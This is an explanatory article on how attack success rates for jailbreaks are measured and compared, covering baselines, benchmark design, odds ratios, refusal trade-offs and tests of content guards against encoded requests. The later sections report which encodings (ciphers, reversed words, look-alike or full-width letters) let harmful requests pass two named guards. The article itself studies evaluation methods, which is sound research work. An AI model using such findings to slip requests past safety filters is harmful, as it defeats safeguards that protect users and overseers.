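# Comparing attack success rates fairly: baselines, permissive models and small samples

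## What an attack success rate counts

Developers of AI chat models train them to refuse harmful requests, and many also add filters that block such requests or the answers to them. A jailbreak, or attack, is a way of presenting a harmful request so that these safeguards fail. The attacker might encode the request, translate it or set it inside fiction. The measure that researchers most often report about attacks is the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests sent in attacked form that they judged the model to have answered. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) traces the ASR to earlier work on neural networks, where it measured how often a small change to an input led to a wrong output. People now use it to rank models by safety and attacks by strength, and to argue that a new defence works.

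Take two invented models, A and B, and a single attack. Model A answers 55% of a set of harmful requests when they arrive plainly and 60% when they arrive under attack. Model B answers 2% plainly and 30% under attack. Model A has twice the ASR of model B. Yet a user who had never heard of the attack could already get nearly everything that model A gives away, and the attack moved A by only 5 percentage points, against 28 for B. Anyone who saw just the 60 and the 30 might conclude that the attack works better on A, which is backwards. (Model A did have less room to rise, with 45 refusals in every hundred left to overturn. That doesn't rescue the conclusion: a net gain of 5 out of 45 is 11%, and 28 out of 98 is 29%.)

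### From request to rate

A test begins with a harmful request in ordinary words, called the seed prompt or base prompt. For example, it might ask for help building a phishing website, a fake page that collects other people's passwords. The tester applies the attack, which turns the seed prompt into a second text with the same aim but a different form, and sends that text to the model. The model may refuse or answer in full, but often it does neither, and instead gives a warning followed by half the instructions, or a fluent paragraph about another subject.

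A judge then decides whether the response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a program or another AI model, and it gives a yes or no for each pair of request and response. In early studies it was often a program that looked for stock refusal phrases and marked everything else as a success. This method costs almost nothing to run and anyone can repeat it, but a response can avoid the phrases and still contain no help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) traces the later move to trained classifiers and model judges, which use substantially different definitions of success.

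*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful judge, a language model that scored every response from 0 to 1 on three counts: how far it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a prepared list of harmful details it contained. A response counted as a success only if it reached 0.75 for both compliance and relevance and 0.5 for the list. Members of the team also labelled 600 responses by hand and reviewed the disagreements. The automatic verdict matched the human one in 89% of cases, and most of the errors were successes that the judge had missed.

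The tester repeats all this for every request in the set and divides. With 200 requests and 60 successes, the ASR is 30%. In symbols, for n requests P, their responses R and a judge J that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(Rᵢ, Pᵢ)

An attack success rate (ASR) usually counts requests rather than attacks, despite its name. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version as the share of requests that get at least one response the judge counts as a success, whereas Maple and colleagues divide by the number of responses. If a tester sends ten requests five times each, and every request draws exactly one harmful answer, the ASR is 20% of responses and 100% of requests.

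### What the model answers anyway

The baseline compliance rate is the share of the requests that the model answers when the tester sends them without the attack. The division and the rest of the test stay the same. Maple and colleagues call it the baseline unsafe-response rate. Others call it "baseline ASR", although the test involves no attack.

For leading models and the most serious subjects, this rate is now close to zero. For a July 2026 report, Timm and colleagues sent four such models 360 plain requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They sent each request ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten responses passed the judge. Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one each, and Grok 4.5 answered fifteen, seven of them from a group of 36 technical requests on radiological and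 nuclear matters. The zero for Claude Fable 5 is a result for the whole service, not the model alone, because the provider's interface blocked every plain request before the model produced anything.

A permissive model answers many of a test's harmful requests without any attack. Nguyen and colleagues tested three small, older open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) on 50 plain requests. One judge found that Vicuna-7B answered 24% of them, and Llama 2-7B and Qwen3-8B answered none. The researchers also searched automatically for strings of characters that weaken refusal when added to a request. Under that attack, the rates were 34% for Vicuna, 28% for Qwen3 and 18% for Llama 2. Vicuna has the highest ASR but the smallest gain, 10 points compared with 28 for Qwen3, so the invented pair above is plausible. With 50 requests, the gap between 34% and 28% is only three requests,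 which chance could easily explain. The 18-point gap between the two gains is nine requests.

A low baseline is weak evidence of a low rate under attack. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every plain request, but low-skill attackers got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time, depending on the subject. This clearly illustrates why Maple and colleagues treat baseline safety and robustness to jailbreaks as related but separate properties.

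A baseline may also be high because some of the requests are harmless. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from a large earlier study by Chu and colleagues. Baseline compliance in that study ranged from 31% for Llama 2 7B to 52% for Vicuna 7B, and in some categories it reached 80 to 94%. The requests included questions about how to do well on adult dating apps and how adult websites charge their subscribers. Of ten requests filed under political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that a model could not answer without clearly breaking OpenAI's usage policy at the time, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly harmless.

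Answering questions this mild doesn't make a model permissive in a worrying way. Timm and colleagues checked whether their own requests were too mild by asking each of their four models to label every request as harmful or harmless. All but one of the 1,440 labels were "harmful", but they also counted a blocked or refused labelling attempt as "harmful", which makes the check weaker for a service that blocks nearly everything.

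### Three uses of the same number

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know how unsafe it is under attack. The right number for this is the ASR itself, compared with the failure rate they are willing to accept. It makes no difference to them, or to a victim, whether the attack caused a harmful answer or the model would have given it anyway. By this standard, model A, at 60%, is the worse of the two invented models.

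How much an attack adds is a separate question, which matters to people who study attacks or want to know how well safety training holds up under pressure. They need to compare the same model with and without the attack, using the same requests, settings and judge. By this measure, model B does worse. Some researchers outside the study of jailbreaks build the baseline into the definition of the ASR. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), on image classification, includes only inputs that the model classifies correctly before anyone tampers with them. *SoundBreak* (2026), on attacks through the audio track, follows the same rule, so that mistakes the model would make anyway don't inflate the rate. The jailbreak studies above divide by all the requests, so readers need the baseline as a separate figure.

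A tester may also want to know which of two models, or which of two attacks, is worse. To compare models, she has to hold the attack, the requests, the number of attempts and the judge fixed, while to compare attacks she holds the model fixed and varies the attack. She also has to define "worse", because the ranking of the invented pair reverses depending on whether it means "answers more under attack" or "loses more to the attack".

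NIST, the US standards agency, reported that R1-0528, an older DeepSeek model, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for US reference models. This is strong evidence that R1-0528 is more dangerous under this jailbreak, but it doesn't show how much of the 94% the jailbreak contributed. A rate without the jailbreak of either 5% or 80% would be consistent with the result. At 5%, the developer would need to harden refusals that already exist, whereas at 80% there would be hardly any refusals to harden.

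### Estimates, estimands and two conditions

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when it is valid to compare two ASRs, and they start with an example from medicine. Suppose doctors randomly assign patients to a new treatment or the standard one and follow them for three years. In the new-treatment group 65% survive, compared with 40% in the other. The new treatment had the higher survival rate among these patients, but the claim that it is better is about patients in general, most of whom weren't in the trial. The survival rate in the trial is an estimate. The quantity the doctors are trying to learn, called the estimand, is the survival rate the treatment would produce across the whole population of patients. Even with a perfect estimate, they would still have to judge whether the treatment is better overall, since it could prolong life but have worse side effects or cost more.

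Suppose a new jailbreak has a measured success rate of 65% and its rival has one of 40%. These figures describe one batch of requests, one configuration of the model and one judge's verdicts. The estimand for each jailbreak is the probability that it succeeds on a request of the kind the tester cares about. To define that probability, she has to state what counts as a harmful answer, which population of requests she has in mind, and what the attacker may do (how many tries, what access to the model). In practice, she uses a judge to approximate the true criterion of success and a list of some dozens or hundreds of requests to represent the population.

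From this, Chouldechova and colleagues derive two conditions that together suffice for a meaningful comparison. One, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands must be quantities of the same kind. Comparing two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under an old one would fail this condition, however many patients had enrolled. Some published comparisons of ASRs fail it too, for instance when one rate allows a single attempt per request and the other allows hundreds. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of attacks on image classifiers, contains an early warning about this problem. It discusses two attacks on the same network, with reported ASRs of 92.2% and 100%, and argues that a reader cannot rank them from those values without knowing how each paper defined success, including any limit on the number of queries.

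The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate has to measure the quantity it is meant to estimate. This condition fails when the "harmful" requests are harmless, or when a judge errs more often on one model's answers than on another's. Using the same procedure for both models does not guarantee validity. If a developer has trained a new version of a model on the test's requests, for example, the same test gives a valid result only for the old version. Measurements can also be valid when the procedures differ. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a test for toxic speech in Canada, which should use one definition of toxicity but different materials in English and French.

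A comparison can meet both conditions and still be worthless if the tester chose a bad estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a tester who defines an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". The tester could measure the rate of such responses almost perfectly but would learn nothing about safety.

### Bias and noise

Two kinds of error can make an estimate differ from its estimand, and only one, sampling noise, shrinks as the data grow. Sampling noise comes from which requests happen to be in the test and from randomness in the model's responses. Suppose a model would answer 30% of all requests of some kind under attack. A test of 50 such requests would produce 15 successes on average, but it could easily produce 12 or 18, for a reported ASR of 24% or 36%. With several thousand requests, the rate would be close to 30%.

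Bias is an error that pushes the rate the same way each time. Suppose 20 of every 100 requests in a test are harmless questions that any model would answer, and the model being tested refuses every truly harmful request. Its baseline compliance rate will be 20% whether the test has a hundred requests or a hundred thousand, so a larger test only makes people more confident in the wrong number. Careful papers usually supply confidence intervals and significance tests, but these deal only with noise, which is why Chouldechova and colleagues put validity ahead of them.

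Subtracting the baseline from the rate under attack removes bias that raises both rates equally, such as the effect of the harmless questions. Suppose an attack succeeds on a quarter of the truly harmful requests in that same test. The rate under attack is then 40% and the baseline is 20%, so the difference is 20 points, which is much closer to the true 25% than 40% is. If a judge misreads the answers to encoded requests, however, the error affects only the rate under attack, and subtraction removes none of it.

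## A benchmark that sends every request with and without an attack

To subtract a baseline, a tester has to measure it on the same requests as the attack, with the same settings and judge. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes shared tests for AI systems, built its jailbreak benchmark this way. For version 1.0, Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm, and sent each one without an attack to eight open-weight models. They then applied known attacks to the same requests and sent the results to the same models under the same conditions. Each test was one message and one reply. The team implemented twelve attacks but analysed only eleven, because of a limitation in the judge.

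The judge, a group of language models, gave each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gave. In nine of the eleven categories, a 2 on either score made the response unsafe, so a reply could fail for endorsing a crime even if it didn't explain how to commit it. In the other two, privacy and sexual content, only practical help counted. These rules come from AILuminate, MLCommons' existing safety test for plain requests, so the baseline is tied to a general safety standard. Maple and colleagues argue that other jailbreak benchmarks measure the baseline against a definition of harm written for the attack study itself.

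The main result for each model is its Resilience Gap. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, defined it as:

Resilience Gap = safe-response rate for plain requests − safe-response rate under attack

Since every response counts as either safe or unsafe, this gap equals the ASR minus the baseline compliance rate. It is positive when the model gave unsafe responses more often under attack and negative when it gave them less often.

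### Results for the eight models

Across all eight models, 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack, an average gap of 7.57 points. This average combines two very different groups. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had a mean gap of about 21 points. Of the five larger ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. If all eight models count equally, the average gap for the five larger ones must have been slightly below zero.

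Larger models resisted attacks better, but Maple and colleagues call this finding preliminary because they tested so few models. The way they prepared the attacks is another reason for caution. Most attacks come in several versions, and the team kept the versions that had the highest success rates in trials on three models. Two of the three, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, were small, so the attacks may have suited small models better.

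Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the eight models in the final test, and it had also helped generate the prompts for one of the eleven attacks. Maple and colleagues calculated how much that attack could have raised the model's rate under attack, R. In the worst case, the attack succeeded every time, and removing it would lower R by (1 − R)/10, or 6 points for a model with a rate of 40%. This bound doesn't cover the advantage that all eleven attacks may have gained from the trial runs.

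### Why a model might look safer under attack

A negative gap is strange because it means an attacker would do better on average by sending the plain request. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations but say they cannot distinguish between them from their results. The model may have failed to decode or follow the altered request and produced something harmless, which could partly explain why encoding attacks had low success rates. The judge may have missed harmful content in a response that was itself encoded or oddly formatted. The model may also have recognised the form of the attack and refused it. The text generation settings could also have contributed.

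These explanations have different consequences. If the model didn't understand the request, a more capable version may be unsafe. If the judge missed harmful answers, the model is already unsafe. If the model recognised the attack and refused it, that is a real defence, but a model that reacts only to the attack's form may also refuse harmless requests written the same way, and may have no protection against unfamiliar forms.

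Chance could also produce a small gap in either direction. Each model answered each request once without an attack, and 234 of the 2,112 responses were unsafe, which gives the overall baseline of 11.08%. Each model's baseline rests on 264 responses, so the 3.3-point gap for GPT-OSS 120B amounts to about nine responses.

Even a real negative gap doesn't show that every attack failed, because it is an average over eleven attacks. For example, a model might answer 12% of plain requests, 6% under each of ten attacks, and 40% under the eleventh. The average under attack is about 9%, a gap of −3 points, but an attacker who uses the eleventh attack gets answers more than three times as often as with plain requests.

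### Why the two versions of the benchmark are not comparable

The gap of 7.57 points is much smaller than the one MLCommons found in October 2025 with version 0.5 of the benchmark. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the average safety score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 points under attack, and 35 of them received a lower safety grade. The two averages alone don't show that models became more than twice as resistant in a year.

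Maple and colleagues warn against this reading, since the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. MLCommons sent 1,200 public requests in twelve categories for the earlier baseline, without the selection that produced the later 264. The mix of models alone could account for much of the difference, as the smaller models in version 1.0 had a mean gap of about 21 points, close to the earlier average. Nobody outside the project can check this properly, because MLCommons published the version 0.5 results without naming the models.

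In version 0.5, MLCommons found no system that did better under attack than on plain requests, but in version 1.0 three out of eight did. Newer models may have learned to recognise common attacks, but a change in the attacks or the judge could also explain the difference. To find out whether models improved, MLCommons would have to run one version of the benchmark on both old and new models.

### How the choice of requests sets the baseline

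Maple and colleagues sent about 12,000 requests from AILuminate's public practice set to twelve screening models. They kept a request only if at least two of the twelve responses were unsafe, which they took as evidence that the request could draw out harmful content. Within each category, they ranked the remaining requests by how many models had responded safely and kept the top 75. Two people then picked 24 of the 75, favouring short, direct requests with a clear harmful aim that would be easy to rewrite as attacks.

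The first filter removes requests that every model refuses, and the ranking pushes out those that most models answer. An attack can't raise the response rate on a request that every model already answers, and a request that no model ever answers may be unable to produce a harmful response at all. But this selection keeps the baseline between those extremes, so 11.08% isn't an estimate of how often these models answer harmful requests in general. Requiring three unsafe responses instead of two would probably have raised the baseline, while dropping the requirement would probably have lowered it and left more room for the rate to rise under attack.

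The filter also favors requests that scored high by chance on a noisy measure, and such scores tend to fall when the requests are tested again. Every chosen request had drawn an unsafe response from at least two of the twelve screening models, or 17%, but the eight models in the final test gave unsafe responses only 11% of the time. The final models may just have been safer, but the judge's mistakes during screening could also explain the drop. The judge was prone to marking safe responses as unsafe, and two such mistakes were enough to let a request through. There is no reason to expect the same mistakes on the same requests in the final test.

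The practice set is public, so developers may also have trained their models to refuse these particular requests. That would lower the baseline without necessarily making the models harder to attack, which would widen the gap. Maple and colleagues plan to switch to AILuminate's unpublished official set in later versions.

None of this invalidates the paired design, because the same requests are sent with and without an attack. But a different selection of requests from these 264 could produce a different gap for the same models and attacks.

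### Difference, conversion share and odds ratio

Subtraction is only one way to compare two rates. Suppose the invented models A and B from earlier have new figures. Out of 100 requests, A answers 60 without an attack and 80 with one, while B answers 5 without an attack and 30 with one. Suppose also that, under attack, each model still answers every request it answered without one.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Model that looks worse |
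|---|---|---|---|
| Rate under attack | 80% | 30% | A |
| Difference | 20 points | 25 points | B |
| Share of refused requests converted | 50% (20 of 40) | 26% (25 of 95) | A |
| Odds ratio | 2.7 | 8.1 | B |

The difference, which the Resilience Gap measures, is the number of extra harmful answers the attack produces per hundred requests. It is the natural choice for estimating how much additional harm to expect if an attack becomes popular. Its weakness is that the success rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits the possible increase for models with high baselines. Model A already answers 60 requests in every hundred, so even a perfect attack could add only 40 points, whereas a perfect attack on model B would add 95. Maple and colleagues point out the same problem in their own results, where an attack can add less to groups of requests with high baselines.

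The conversion share avoids the ceiling by counting only requests that the model refuses without the attack, so a perfect attack would score 100% on either model. It is the chance that the attack overturns a refusal, which is useful to a developer who wants to know how far to rely on refusals. But the two models' shares are based on different requests. A answers most requests, so the 40 it refuses are probably among the most blatant in the set, while the 95 that B refuses must include many that A would answer without the attack. A fairer comparison would use only the requests that both models refuse without the attack.

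The odds of an answer are the number of answered requests divided by the number refused, and the odds ratio is the odds with the attack divided by the odds without it. For A, the odds rise from 60/40, or 1.5, to 80/20, or 4, a ratio of 2.7. For B, they rise from 5/95 to 30/70, a ratio of 8.1. Odds have no upper limit, so a high baseline doesn't hold the ratio down in the same way. To match B's ratio, A would have to answer 92 requests under attack. The odds ratio is therefore useful for asking whether an attack shifts two models equally strongly from different starting points. This assumes that the strength of an attack is how much it multiplies the odds, and the data can't show whether that is the right measure.

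Odds ratios are also easy to misread and unstable when the baseline is near zero. B answers six times as many requests under attack as without one, but its odds ratio of 8.1 can be misread as eight times as many. If B had answered 2 plain requests instead of 5, the odds ratio would have risen from 8.1 to 21, while the difference would have grown only from 25 to 28 points. With a baseline of zero, as Claude Fable 5 had in FAR.AI's test, the odds ratio is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero.

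The rate under attack still matters for deciding whether a model is safe enough to use, so MLCommons publishes a grade alongside the gap. The grade compares the model's rate of unsafe responses with that of a fixed reference model. A model that answers nearly everything could get a very poor grade even though its gap is tiny.

If a paper reports the baseline and the rate under attack, readers can calculate the difference and the odds ratio, but not always the conversion share. They can calculate it in the example only because we assumed that no request went from answered to refused.

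### What the totals leave out

Each request in a paired test has one of four outcomes for a given model and attack:

| | Answered under attack | Refused under attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Answered plainly** | a | b |
| **Refused plainly** | c | d |

With n requests in total, the baseline is (a + b)/n and the rate under attack is (a + c)/n. The difference is (c − b)/n, because the requests in cell a count toward both rates and cancel out. The conversion share is c/(c + d). For model A in the example, a is 60, b is 0, and c and d are both 20.

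Without the assumption that b is 0, a paper that reports only A's totals, 60 and 80, leaves A's conversion share uncertain. The attack might have converted 20 refused requests and lost none, or it might have converted all 40 refused requests and caused the model to refuse 20 that it had answered before. A's conversion share could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. For B, with totals of 5 and 30, the range is only 26% to 32%. The missing cells therefore matter most for models with high baselines, where people most need a measure other than the difference.

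Paired results matter for negative gaps too. Suppose a model answers 12 of 100 harmful requests when asked plainly and 9 under a particular attack. The attack may have worked on none of the 88 requests the model refused when asked plainly, or it may have worked on 9 of them while the model refused all 12 it had answered before. In the second case, the attack produces nine harmful answers that asking plainly doesn't, even though the gap is −3 points. An attacker who used both methods would then get 21 answers.

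Maple and colleagues publish each model's safe-response rate before and after the attacks but not its results for each request. They have reason to be careful, since matched records of prompts and responses would show people which attacks work. MLCommons keeps the records for authorised auditors. Publishing only the four counts for each model, without prompt text, would be much less risky and would let readers calculate the conversion share.

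Some requests move between cells without any attack. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer a request it refused the first time. A tester can measure this by sending every plain request twice and filling in the same table for the two runs. If 5 of 100 requests move from refused to answered between the plain runs, and 20 move when she applies the attack, the attack can't be credited with all 20.

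### Permissive models and mild requests

Even with all four counts, a reader can't tell whether a high baseline comes from a permissive model or from mild requests. This was the doubt about the 160 requests of Chu and colleagues, who took sixteen categories of forbidden use from the policies of large AI companies and wrote ten requests for each. They also reported that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often on requests about political activities, at over 80%, even though OpenAI bans such uses.

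Chouldechova and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because they found only one clear violation among the ten political requests. Many of the others began with "can you" and gave no details, so they could reasonably be read as questions about the model's abilities. One was for campaign materials but didn't mention politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing request. Another was for persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, and Llama 3 returned a bland template with blanks for the candidate's name and district. In the sample responses the researchers examined, Llama 3 refused only the clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-written messages.

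So a model that refused almost exactly what OpenAI's policy prohibited would look permissive on this part of the test. But Chouldechova and colleagues give a detailed verdict for only one of the sixteen categories in their audit, and several of their borderline verdicts depend on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a campaign, which the policy also prohibited. A stricter reader might find more than one clear violation, but it is hard to see how anyone could count all ten as clear violations.

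Results from other tests support this. Llama 2 7B answered none of the 50 plain requests in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, but its baseline was 31% on the requests used by Chu and colleagues. The judges differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the requests also differed in seriousness.

Comparing several models on the same requests can help separate the two explanations. A request that nearly every model answers, including the cautious ones, is probably mild, while a model that answers what most others refuse is probably permissive. The screening by Maple and colleagues does something similar, because its ranking favours requests that most of the twelve models handled safely. A high baseline on their 264 requests is therefore better evidence of a permissive model than one on an unscreened list. The method can still fail when models share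 a weakness, since a dangerous request that they all answer would look mild, so someone also has to read the requests.

### Harmless requests as controls

Testing only harmful requests creates the opposite problem, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe" and recommend reading safety scores together with measures of what a system can do. Adding harmless control requests and counting how often the model refuses them tests for this more directly. The most informative controls sound like harmful requests, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

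Some public rankings now include this check. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index also tests whether models still refuse under common attacks. To interpret an attack's results, though, a tester needs separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, because a model can reduce one kind of error by making more of the other.

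*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used signal detection theory to describe that trade-off. Psychologists use the theory to separate how well a person can detect a signal from how ready the person is to report one. Here, a harmful request is the signal and a refusal is the report. In this account, each request appears dangerous to the model to some degree, and the model refuses those above a cutoff. Harmful requests appear more dangerous on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between the groups and the position of the cutoff can be calculated from the refusal rate for each group.

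Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. The two measures are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, measures how readily the model refuses in general, and is lower for a model that refuses more.

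Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Its developer changes the instructions, and it now refuses 98% and 31%. Its ability to tell the two kinds of request apart, measured by d′, is still a little over 2.5, but c, which measures its bias toward refusing, has moved from 0 to about −0.8. The baseline compliance rate has fallen fivefold, from 10% to 2%, because the model now refuses more requests of both kinds.

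Gupta and Tanwisuth found roughly this pattern when they varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests, and tested 13 models. Ten of the models received the same 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. All 13 were more inclined to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed answering, with an average c of 0.30 compared with 0.55. The priority had a smaller and less consistent effect on d′. Making the instructions more explicit lowered c from 0.51 to 0.36 but left d′ almost unchanged, at 2.36 and 2.41.

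The models differed much more, with d′ ranging from 0.98 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These values don't rank the models reliably, because Gemini and the two other proprietary models received only 28 to 30 requests each, and the estimates changed when Gupta and Tanwisuth compared all 13 models on the same small set. The main result for system prompts held up in that comparison.

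A more serious limitation is that the calculation counts every response except an outright refusal as a non-refusal. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon but offers safe alternatives is counted the same as one that gives full instructions. The model that sorted the responses was also unreliable. One person checked 105 of its labels and agreed with 69%, and most of the disagreements were about this kind of safe help. The values of d′ and c therefore describe when models refuse and don't directly measure how often a model causes harm.

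The same calculation could help to explain a negative gap, although Gupta and Tanwisuth didn't test jailbreaks. The tester would send harmful and harmless requests both plainly and in attacked form. Suppose the model that answers 12 of 100 harmful requests sent plainly and 9 under attack refuses all the others. Suppose it also refuses 10% of harmless requests sent plainly and 40% of those sent in attacked form. Then d′ falls from about 2.5 to 1.6, and c falls from about 0.05 to −0.54. The attack has made the model worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the model looks safer only because it refuses more requests of both kinds when they are written in that form. If it had still refused just 10% of the harmless requests under attack, d′ would have risen slightly, to 2.6, and the tester would have had some reason to believe that the model resists the attack.

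## Encoded requests and the controls they need

An encoding rewrites a text by a fixed rule, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. Examples are Morse code and Base64, which programs use to send data through channels that accept only ordinary characters. In an encoding attack, the attacker encodes a harmful request and sends it to the model, usually inside a sentence that names the encoding. The attacker hopes the model can decode the request but won't refuse it, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English.

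As with any attack, a high success rate doesn't show that the encoding worked, because the model may answer the same requests in plain English. Encoded requests can also fail because the model can't decode them, so a low success rate doesn't show that the model is safe. A model that treats the message as random characters might reply with a guess at its meaning or a question about it. That reply is harmless, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a request it had decoded.

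Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) argued in *Jailbroken* that encodings work because a model's pretraining, on a huge and varied body of text, covers far more than its later training in refusal. Large models of the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, had learned Base64 in pretraining and could follow instructions written in it, but their refusal training probably contained nothing so unnatural. They called this mismatched generalization. If they are right, an encoding works only on a model that can decode it and hasn't learned to refuse requests in that form, so a weak model may resist the attack only because it can't decode the request.

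In the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues found that role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, averaged across the eight models. The category that contains encoding attacks was one of four with rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. The overall baseline was 11.08%, so encoding seems to have added at most about four percentage points. Maple and colleagues say the low rate may mean that models failed to decode the requests rather than refused them, since a model that isn't capable enough to interpret a request responds harmlessly.

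Their published results don't show which of these happened. An average over eight models could include several that decoded nothing and one or two that answered a great deal, and MLCommons withholds each model's results for each attack category. It also withholds which requests went with which attacks, so the plain rate for the requests in this category may not be exactly 11.08%. The judge marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe when Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, so a difference of a few points could come from the judge alone.

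### Nineteen encodings and two guards

A content guard is a classifier that screens requests before they reach the model. It is easier to test than a model because it returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, so the tester needs no judge. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two open-weight guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful requests from a public test set and 100 harmless requests on the same topics. Each guard received all 200 requests in plain text and in each of 19 encodings. Twelve of these were ciphers and codes such as Base64 and Morse, two reversed the order of the words or characters, and five changed only the surface of the text, for instance by swapping letters for look-alikes or inserting invisible characters. All 19 are exactly reversible, which the team's software checked for every encoder.

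In plain text, both guards blocked nearly all the harmful requests: Llama Guard 3 blocked 98 and WildGuard 99. They differed much more on the harmless requests, of which Llama Guard 3 blocked 23 and WildGuard 45. Someone who saw only the encoded-text results could easily have blamed that 22-point difference on the encodings.

Neither guard blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful requests in any of the twelve ciphers and codes, and in nearly every case they blocked none. Blocking 0 of 100 requests is compatible with a true block rate of up to about 4%. Results for the surface changes were mixed. Llama Guard 3 blocked 92 harmful requests written in look-alike letters, and WildGuard blocked 75. For full-width characters, the wide letters used alongside Chinese and Japanese text, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.

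An encoded request in this study differed from a plain one in two ways, because the team also placed it inside a wrapper, a fixed sentence that said the request was encoded and named the encoding. A guard might react to that sentence instead of to the encoded text. To find out, Zhang, Feng and colleagues put the plain requests inside the same sentence. Crossing the wrapper with the encoding gives four possible inputs, of which they report three:

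| | Plain text | Encoded text |
|---|---|---|
| **No wrapper** | reported | not reported |
| **Wrapper** | reported | reported |

The change from the top left cell to the bottom left is the effect of the wrapper, and the change from the bottom left to the bottom right is the effect of the encoding. The empty cell would show whether the encoding has the same effect when an attacker doesn't name it.

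For each input, the team subtracted the percentage of harmless requests that the guard blocked from the percentage of harmful ones. A guard that blocks everything scores zero on this measure, as does one that blocks nothing. Three of their ten published comparisons show what the extra condition adds:

| Guard and encoding | Plain | Plain in wrapper | Encoded in wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, reversed word order | 75 | 68 | 36 |
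| WildGuard, look-alike letters | 54 | 36 | 52 |
| WildGuard, combining marks | 54 | 55 | 20 |

The wrapper lowered Llama Guard 3's score by 7 points, which chance could explain. Reversing the words lowered it by another 32 points (95% interval 16 to 48), so the encoding accounted for most of the drop.

For look-alike letters, WildGuard's plain and encoded figures were close, at 54 and 52, because two effects nearly cancelled out. The wrapper lowered the figure by 18 points (interval 4 to 32), and the encoding then raised it by 16 (interval 1 to 31). The wrapper differed between encodings only in the encoding's name, so on these 200 requests changing the name alone was enough to move WildGuard's figure from 55 to 36. The 18-point drop was the only one of the ten wrapper effects whose interval excluded zero, and it may not hold up on other requests. Even so, it is a good reason to test plain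 requests in the exact wrapper that the attack will use.

Combining marks are accents and similar signs attached to letters. WildGuard blocked 25 of the harmful requests written with them, fewer than the 44 harmless plain requests it blocked inside the same wrapper, so Zhang, Feng and colleagues dropped the condition from their main findings. But the 20-point difference in the table implies that WildGuard blocked only about 5 harmless requests in the same encoding. The 25 correct blocks look like noise next to the 44 false alarms, but comparing them with the 5 suggests that the guard could still tell some harmful requests from harmless ones.

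Testing harmless requests can also reveal problems with a guard that seems to do well. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, placed requests inside computer code. Llama Guard 3 blocked 94% of the harmful requests both in plain text and in code, but the share of harmless requests it blocked rose from 10% in plain text to 61% in code. Much of its apparent resistance may therefore have come from a tendency to block code, whether or not the request was harmful.

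### Whether the guard decoded the text

When a guard passes an encoded harmful request, it may have failed to recover the content, or it may have recovered the content and returned "safe" anyway. Zhang, Feng and colleagues wanted to distinguish these failures because more training on verdicts can fix only the second. They trained a probe, a simple classifier run on the numbers inside the guard's network, to separate harmful from harmless plain-text requests, then applied it unchanged to the encoded requests. If the probe still worked, the guard had presumably recovered some of the meaning.

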